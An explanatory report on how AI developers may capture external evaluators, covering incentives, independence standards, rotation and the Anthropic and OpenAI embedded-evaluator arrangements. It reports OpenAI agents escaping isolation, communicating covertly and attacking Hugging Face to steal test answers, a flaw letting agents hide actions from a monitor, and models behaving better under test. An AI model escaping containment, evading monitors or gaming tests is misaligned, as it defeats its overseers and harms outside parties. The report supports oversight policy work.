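# Capture of external AI evaluators by developers: independence, rotation and the power to block a release

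## Who evaluates AI models and how developers can influence them

An external AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or inspects its safety practices. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models and, before many releases, also let outsiders test them. The developer normally decides whom to invite, what they may see and how long they have, and sometimes it pays them. Customers, investors and governments must rely on the results because few others have access. Accountants and pollution auditors have worked on similar terms for much longer, and much of what people know about how such arrangements fail comes from those fields.

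### What outside evaluators do

In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks or questions to find out what it can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or help with dangerous biology. Developers use the results to choose safeguards, such as making the public version decline certain requests. A behaviour test examines what the model tends to do unprompted, such as whether it lies or takes actions outside its assignment. Evaluators can also inspect the company's safety practices. METR's *Updates*, a list of posts by the best-known evaluator, includes one such job from March 2026, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. For the risk that models pursue their own aims, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates periodic assessment of a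 whole company as much more promising than a check on one model on the day of its release.

Test results need a lot of interpretation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test. Evaluators also worry that models recognise tests and behave better during them. Independence matters here because when the evidence allows both a mild and a harsh reading, an evaluator can choose the mild one without writing anything false, and an outsider will struggle to tell leniency from honest judgement.

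METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that spun out of the Alignment Research Center in 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, among other things. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's industry group. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

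Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), but these still need developers' consent to test their models. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the two companies agreed in August 2024 to show the US institute their models before release, under memoranda with no legal force.

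Commercial firms also evaluate models. Vals AI builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In February 2025, Scale AI became the first outside company that the US institute authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* noted that Scale AI's main business was selling training data for AI. The developers it might assess are therefore its natural customers.

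### A small field with new money

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. These organisations are small. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, according to CNBC (2026). The developers whose models they evaluate employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

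External evaluators have started to receive more funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which CNBC compared with the $13.6 million in total contributions in METR's 2024 tax filing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative, more than the filing shows for that whole year. Even so, the growth is large. Vals AI, a for-profit company, also announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

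The source of an evaluator's funding matters as much as the amount. METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. METR's founder Beth Barnes described a looser earlier policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, under which METR accepted donations from individual lab employees as long as senior decision-makers were not involved and the total stayed under half of its funding. SecureBio asks for-profit firms to cover the cost of some assessments, takes no payment for others, and discloses which assessments were paid for.

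### Capture and its channels

An evaluator is captured when its scope, findings or silence serve the developer it assesses, whether or not anyone has paid a bribe. The opposite is independence, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines strictly. Independent evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An evaluator that can publish freely about this year's model but has no assurance of access to next year's does not meet the last requirement.

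A developer can influence an evaluation from the start by choosing evaluators who are lenient or whose expertise doesn't cover the awkward questions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the hazards of auditing AI and notes that it persists even when the evaluators are third parties. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself chose METR to write a post-mortem, though METR took no payment for the work.

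Developers who pay their evaluators influence them mainly through the prospect of another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an evaluator would stop getting business after an unfavourable report. An often cited example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's books. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, present the case as a warning for AI, where many assessors are small enough for one client to matter a great deal.

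An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them for access. METR uses a large amount of free computing on developers' models and often needs models that are not available to the public. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Developers also control how much time evaluators get. Before the release of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, SecureBio agreed to an evaluation period of five business days and cut the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit evaluator, says the usual notice before a public release is 10 to 14 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

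A developer that controls publication can undermine an evaluator's honest work after it is finished. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product and controlled the public's access to the audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the conflicted reporting that followed as a case of a company manipulating a consultant's work. A confidentiality clause can also, less visibly, prevent the public from learning about shortcomings an evaluator finds.

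Engineers at an evaluator who hope to join a developer later also have a reason not to make enemies there. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with regulators who move to firms they once oversaw. They add the reverse case, in which an evaluator who came from a developer may still own shares in it that the share plan does not yet let them sell.

Social ties are the hardest source of developer influence to eliminate. METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI developers, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are to be expected, since anyone with enough expertise to evaluate these systems has probably encountered the people who build them. A rule barring evaluators who know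 anyone at a developer would exclude most competent candidates.

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computing, funding and model access behind it, were never more than partially independent. They use the term "structural capture", from the researcher Meredith Whittaker, for the pressure that people who depend on industry resources feel to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. The sample is small and most of the teams were far poorer than METR, but METR describes the same mechanism in its own case.

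### Why models of bribery still apply

Most of this influence doesn't require a bribe. A developer can keep inviting the evaluators it found easy to work with and stop inviting the others, for reasons that look like ordinary management. Evaluators can work out that being accommodating will help them get invited back. Most formal theory on corrupt inspectors describes bribery, but it applies to these incentives better than one might expect.

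In the simplest version, the developer offers the inspector a side payment, meaning anything of value in return for leniency. The inspector accepts if the payment is worth more than *d*, the amount that would make up for the expected penalties, damage to reputation and bad conscience that come with misreporting. If the developer gains *G* from a favourable report, any payment between *d* and *G* leaves both better off, so a corrupt deal is possible whenever *G* exceeds *d*.

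Access can influence an evaluator in the same way as cash. Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at 100 (the numbers are invented) and believes that a harsh report would lower its chance of renewal from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. A harsh report then lowers the expected value of its access by 30, which gives it the same incentive as an offer of 30 for a mild report. An evaluator whose *d* is 20 therefore has a reason to soften its findings, even if no one at the developer has offered or threatened anything. The same calculation applies to the prospect of a future contract or job.

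Bribery models are most useful for studying payment, access and jobs. They apply less well to selection, which happens before any bargaining, when the developer looks for an evaluator whose *d* is already low or who will not find the problem. They also apply less well when the developer controls publication, because it can withhold a harsh report instead of paying for a mild one. They are weakest on friendship, which alters the evaluator's conscience and perhaps their beliefs, so that the mild report seems accurate to the person writing it.

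### Rules for independence

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an independent assessment, and several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. It requires that evaluators have enough access to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the assessment's scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators who follow the standard answer a list of questions about these conditions and their conflicts of interest.

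SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, has explained how it applies each part. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and it states in its public report if its access was too limited to support a judgement. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping a set of test tasks that no outsider sees and, where disclosure is appropriate, publishing its own report alongside the developer's.

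These rules mainly address payment and publication. On access, they lead to disclosure, which is useful but doesn't give evaluators more time. SecureBio had four days with Astra, although AEF-1 treats at least 20 business days as often necessary. SecureBio published the shortfall, and OpenAI released the model. An evaluator could refuse to work on such terms, but the developer would probably release the model with one fewer outside check. A developer that knows this has little reason to offer better terms.

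*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more ambitious changes. It found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that those with more usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts. Its proposals include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for a favourable evaluator, as well as cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay evaluators that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

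The requirements become stricter as more depends on the assessment. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, evaluators rely less on the developer's word. They give only rough cost estimates, with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Who assesses | Independence requirements | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One organisation or a small team | Standard conflict-of-interest disclosure | $300,000–$600,000 for weeks to a few months |
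| AAL-2 | Accredited organisation(s), with specialists where needed | Cooling-off periods, revenue from varied sources, disclosed terms | About $1 million or more for several months |
| AAL-3 | Several accredited organisations, engaged for years | Stricter financial disclosure; payment from a source other than the developer; an oversight body that reads unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
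| AAL-4 | Accredited leads and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Possibly security clearances and members from several countries | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The scheme's strongest financial safeguard, a ban on payment by the developer, therefore belongs to a level that nobody can yet deliver. The ban could have been placed lower, because a fund could already pay for an AAL-1 assessment, and METR's donors in effect do so. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which grounds the proposals in practice but also gives some of them an interest in the growth of the field.

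### Rotation, pools, panels and vetoes

Unlike disclosure, rotation interrupts the relationship between an evaluator and a developer by replacing the evaluator after a fixed time or at each assessment. Its effect depends heavily on exactly what is rotated.

If individual evaluators rotate, their organisation keeps the contract. Accenture, for example, could send new staff to Anthropic every year. This weakens friendships, but the firm has as much revenue to lose as before. If organisations rotate, METR might assess a developer one year and Apollo Research the next. An evaluator that must leave regardless of what it writes has no renewal to protect, so the implicit payment of 30 in the earlier example disappears. Some of it returns if the evaluator can hope for another turn later, or for other work from the same company. Each new organisation also has to learn the developer's systems from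 scratch, which is a serious drawback when the whole assessment lasts two weeks.

Random assignment, unlike either of these arrangements, stops the developer from choosing the next evaluator. Someone other than the developer keeps a pool of qualified evaluators and draws one at random for each assessment. If the pool has five members with equal chances and the developer cannot strike names from it, each member has a 20 per cent chance of getting the next job, whatever it wrote in the last one.

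Unlike the members of a pool, all members of a panel assess the same release, so the developer has more people to win over. The number depends on how the panel reaches its verdict. If a single published dissent would be enough to harm the developer, it has to win over every member.

Evaluators also differ in what they can do with a bad result. An evaluator with a veto can stop a release by withholding approval, while an advisory evaluator can only report or publish its findings. AI evaluators are usually advisory, and the developer considers their evaluations before deciding for itself whether to release the model. The influence of advice depends on who hears it, so control over publication matters far more to an advisory evaluator than to one with a veto. A veto gives the developer a stronger reason to capture the evaluator, because it then needs a favourable report to release the model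 at all.

The idea of rotating AI evaluators goes back at least to 2022, when Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields to find lessons for AI auditing. They treated independence as one of five features of an audit system's design, covering, for example, how auditors are selected, how they are paid and whether they must rotate. They focused more on audits of hiring software and facial recognition than on tests of frontier models, and mainly on American institutions. The idea of rotation came from other industries and had not been tried on AI evaluators.

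Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in a September 2026 essay for placing evaluators inside AI companies. He wants the US government to back outside organisations whose staff would sit in a developer's offices, follow its internal messages and have a direct line to officials. These evaluators would have little authority of their own, so the government would have to act if something looked wrong. Leicht thinks familiarity is part of their value because safety researchers talk to people they know and would go quiet around strangers from an intelligence agency. He concedes that it also makes evaluators less likely to be adversarial. He thinks this problem is worst while developers can choose whether to be evaluated at all, and that a government mandate would let evaluators risk more friction with them.

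Social capture would outlast the mandate, though. Leicht says rotating evaluators and enlarging the field can help, but expects blind spots to remain regardless. If evaluators share offices, friends and former employers with the developers and with one another, a replacement may have much the same assumptions as the person who left.

Rotation also requires more than one capable evaluator. Leicht judges that METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, Apollo Research is getting there, and the others are far from it, so a strict rotation rule introduced now would sometimes replace a capable evaluator with a weaker one. To address the remaining blind spots, he proposes that the government oversee the evaluators. This would require some in-house expertise, which the government lacks and which was his reason for proposing outside evaluators in the first place. He calls this an open problem,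 but an easier one than overseeing the training of the models directly.

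## Anthropic and its evaluator from Accenture

Leicht wanted embedded evaluators to have a government mandate. Anthropic started embedding evaluators without one in autumn 2026, choosing them itself and negotiating terms with each.

The plan began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers. Soon afterwards, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access.

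Someone who tests only a finished model has to take the company's word for how it was made. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He named METR as the kind of organisation he had in mind and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Unlike those supervisors, Anthropic's evaluators have no public authority behind them. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

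### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would evaluate it from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

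Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the company helps businesses and governments in many industries use AI and so understands how they use it in practice. Accenture cited Faculty's record of testing models for leading AI developers, which it did not name. Accenture's size probably mattered too. It has about 799,000 people, and Faculty's head, Marc Warner, said that being part of Accenture let Faculty work at a scale that could move the industry. Accenture can therefore help with the shortage of evaluators that worried Leicht. Its experience with corporate customers is less obviously useful for judging whether a training process has produced a deceptive model.

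Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which is weaker than a binding commitment. Anthropic described the money as building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. Neither description includes Faculty's fee. Accenture's investment also gives it a financial interest in the market for evaluations. It plans to evaluate other developers, and as long as developers choose their evaluators, it can earn the money back only if they are willing to hire it.

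The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its AI model. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The partners also planned a joint product for heads of corporate IT, and Accenture now advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform they launched together. Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer and helps sell its models, as well as evaluating them.

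This creates a conflict of interest that has little to do with the evaluation fee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Accenture earns $10 million in profit from the evaluation contract and $200 million from its business built on Claude. A harsh report that lowers the chance of renewing the contract by 30 percentage points costs Accenture $3 million in expected profit. If the report also loses it 5 per cent of the Claude business, that costs another $10 million. Paying Faculty from a public fund, and having someone other than Anthropic decide on renewal, would remove the $3 million loss but not the $10 million one.

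Accenture would also suffer if it covered up a danger that later hurt some of its clients, who number about 9,000. This raises what it stands to lose by misreporting, the *d* of the earlier examples. But it mainly deters Accenture from hiding failures that clients would notice, such as a model leaking their data. Clients are much less likely to discover that Anthropic broke a safety commitment during training, which is one of the things embedded evaluators check.

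### The researchers' letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quoted its minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
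- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture meets the first condition, since it is a separate listed company. It appears to fail the second outright, because its joint business group with Anthropic, which has tens of thousands of trained staff, is a significant tie. On the third, nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic's payments depend on what Faculty finds. Renewing a contract because of a mild report would create that dependence, but it would be very hard to prove.

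The Straits Times carried no reply to the letter from either company, but four weeks later Anthropic published its own test of independence in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under this test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does much better on this test. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

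The two tests exclude different evaluators. A small specialist firm with one large client in AI and no other dealings with that client would pass the letter's test but not Anthropic's. A large consultancy can pass Anthropic's test and still fail the letter's, because it sells AI to its own clients. The letter's test is better for this case, since a harsh report could lose Accenture money even if Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic. But if most large consultancies build services on the leading models, the letter's test rules out the firms best able to supply many evaluators.

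### Selection and payment

Anthropic selects its own evaluators and applies its own criteria for their expertise and independence. The public accounts of its choice of Accenture mention no tender and no approval by an outside body. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities. Anthropic and Accenture agreed that their arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects leading developers to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. A developer would then find it harder to replace a harsh evaluator quietly, if the others could see the same evidence.

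Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed this in June, in its Advanced AI Framework, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* noted. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out the contradiction. Anthropic argues that the work is too important and urgent to wait for a better system. This defence is reasonable for a first contract, but less so for later ones, because an evaluator that hopes for renewal has the incentives that pooled funding is meant to remove. Anthropic gave no date for switching to pooled or government funding.

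In the meantime, Anthropic planned to try different evaluators under different funding arrangements. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that the company was discussing pilots with METR and other organisations, who would use their own money. The METR pilot went ahead, and by 15 October six METR employees had begun working at Anthropic. By then, Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

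The pilots let Anthropic compare evaluators it pays with METR, which it doesn't pay. Critics, among them the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing the industry's money doesn't remove such ties, and working in Anthropic's office every day will probably strengthen the social ones. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

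### Access and publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic's negotiators seem to have started from a different position. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry information to rivals. By 8 October, one of Reuters' sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

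Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. The account of the early talks rests on unnamed sources, but Anthropic confirmed on the record that it wanted the right to approve new firms' reports.

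A week later, it was sorting evaluators into three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object in public | None |
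| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR has the most generous terms. Its six people have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six learn.

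Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text, so readers would at least know about the dispute. Such disputes are likely, because a training detail can be both a trade secret and a clue to how dangerous a model is.

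NDTV's report does not place Faculty in a tier, but Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty therefore had less access in October than the employee-like access Anthropic promised when it introduced the firm in September. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic can also withhold approval for its reports. Faculty would then have the weakest right to publish of the evaluators, despite having the largest commercial ties to Anthropic, and outsiders could learn little from a favourable Faculty report.

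In the first tier, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule against letting developers remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. A trial period is sensible for an evaluator handling dangerous information, but it also lets Anthropic reward the evaluator with access after seeing what it wrote.

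Some of the protections against leaks that developers were discussing could also weaken evaluators. One was to have a developer's employees watch the embedded team at work. Staff are unlikely to speak freely about a broken safety commitment while a colleague is watching, and METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the bar covered whole organisations, a small evaluator would depend on a single developer. Accenture's agreement lets the firm serve Anthropic's competitors, so in its case the bar could cover only individual staff.

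### Ending the work, rotation and releases

No public account includes the length of Faculty's engagement, who can end it or how much notice either side must give. The five years refer to the planned investment. Anthropic could presumably stop paying Faculty when the contract allows, and could end METR's work by withdrawing its access, regardless of who pays METR's salaries. Public attention offers some protection, since dismissing METR just before a critical report would look terrible, but far fewer people would notice if Anthropic let a consultancy's contract lapse a year after an unwelcome report.

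The accounts mention no rotation of people or organisations. Anthropic prefers to use several evaluators at once, which is closer to a panel than to rotation, but its evaluators do not all examine the same thing. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter on weapons, while METR looks at risk across the company. If METR missed or played down a problem in training, SecureBio would have no occasion to notice it. A panel protects against capture only if at least two evaluators examine the same release or practice with enough access to contradict each other.

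Anthropic's published terms give its evaluators no power to block a release. The company describes their work as checking, reporting and informing the public, and insists that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. It also said in September that it would keep training and releasing models while the evaluators worked. Amodei wrote that developers should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm this, which could be read as a condition for release, but he did not say they could block a release. Faculty and METR are both advisory evaluators, and Faculty may not be able to publish its advice.

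The arrangement remained voluntary at the end of 2026. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that work with embedded evaluators had begun and proposed making them one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. He hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic in the meantime. In December, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replied that Anthropic's standards were still badly inadequate as an example, and that the company only sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice. A law could make it harder for Anthropic to dismiss its evaluators after a bad report, but Anthropic could still appoint a business partner unless the law also took the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

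## OpenAI and its four outside assessors

OpenAI promised outside evaluators much the same access as Anthropic did, but it did so after its models had attacked another company. It had let a few researchers in for short periods that summer, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted several days and eventually involved hundreds of agents, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

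METR soon called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of serious incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to find what caused the misbehaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

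OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. They had only two days on site at first, Mother Jones reported, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR refused payment, as it does for all its risk assessments.

The investigators published their report on 26 August and acknowledged its limits. There was too much material for three people to read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident. He also acknowledged that he lacked good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when many work together.

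Much of this has nothing to do with capture. If an unreliable assistant overlooks the worst messages in a log, even an independent investigator may never learn of them. But OpenAI could have eased the problem by giving the three more time. It also decided whether they could come back, which gave them some reason to stay on good terms with the company during the investigation. An outsider can't tell whether that affected the report.

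From 21 July to 11 August that year, METR and Redwood also each had one researcher testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

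OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Altman's pledge and the October dismissals

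On 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The phrase has no agreed definition, but an ordinary employee stays longer than a few weeks, talks to colleagues without asking permission and can read at least some of the company's internal messages.

Ten days later, OpenAI published a fuller account of what it wanted from outside assessors, inviting them to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. A year earlier, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) had presented outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add evidence for them and guard against blind spots. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists the new account's priorities, beginning with OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is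 a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, made up of specific claims that can be tested against evidence.

OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether the team followed its conditions. They would also examine whether training rewards deception and test whether safeguards can be bypassed. OpenAI expected several assessors to divide this work by expertise. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

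In October, while it was still finalising contracts with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face.

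Neither account has been proved, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Balesni also wrote, based on what others told him, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Staff who don't know exactly what led to the dismissals have a reason to tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI's version is entirely correct.

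Balesni said that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. The assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

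The four assessors' terms differ greatly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any single agreement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes the conditions of its work. A dash in the table marks a term that press coverage of the agreements omits.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Access | Approval of staff and interviews | What it may publish | Redactions |
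|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement | – | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | OpenAI's list of METR's access includes no interviews | – | – |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developer's controls and whether OpenAI could detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports, including limitations; staff statements only under special conditions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
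| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and the researchers they consult | Its own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
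| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to monitor and debug training | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | – |

Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. In its report, Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

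The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit on Transluce's work. Its staff will examine at least one such model, including the raw reasoning text the model produces before it answers. If they find that it deceives its testers, the board committee will know, but Transluce can't tell the public. The ban also covers the kind of model that caused OpenAI's best-known failure, the attack on Hugging Face.

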